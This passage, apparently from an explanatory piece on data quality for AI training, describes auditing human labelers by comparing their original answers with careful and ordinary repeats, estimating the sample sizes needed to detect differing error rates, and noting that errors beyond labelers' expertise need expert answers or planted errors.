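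- If labelers guessed at random, the original answers match the careful repeats more often. For the hard-to-check pair with a gap of 3, where random shortcuts reduced accuracy from 95% to 73%, the match rates would be 71% with careful repeats and 61% with ordinary ones.
- If labelers followed a stable cue, the original answers match the ordinary repeats more often, because people use the same cue again. The careful answers should also move away from that cue, for instance toward shorter responses.

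The size of the audit depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. If labelers are wrong on 16% of random queries and 34% of selected ones, as in the earlier example, about 90 careful repeats from each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the error rates are 16% and 21%, it would take about 940 from each. Many projects could collect that many because the developer can pool answers from all labelers instead of judging each person separately.

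The audit can still miss errors that careful labelers can't find. If a labeler lacks the mathematics to check a proof, they may choose the same wrong answer both times, and the developer will count it as correct. For those queries, the developer also needs an expert's answer, or an error that someone planted in advance.
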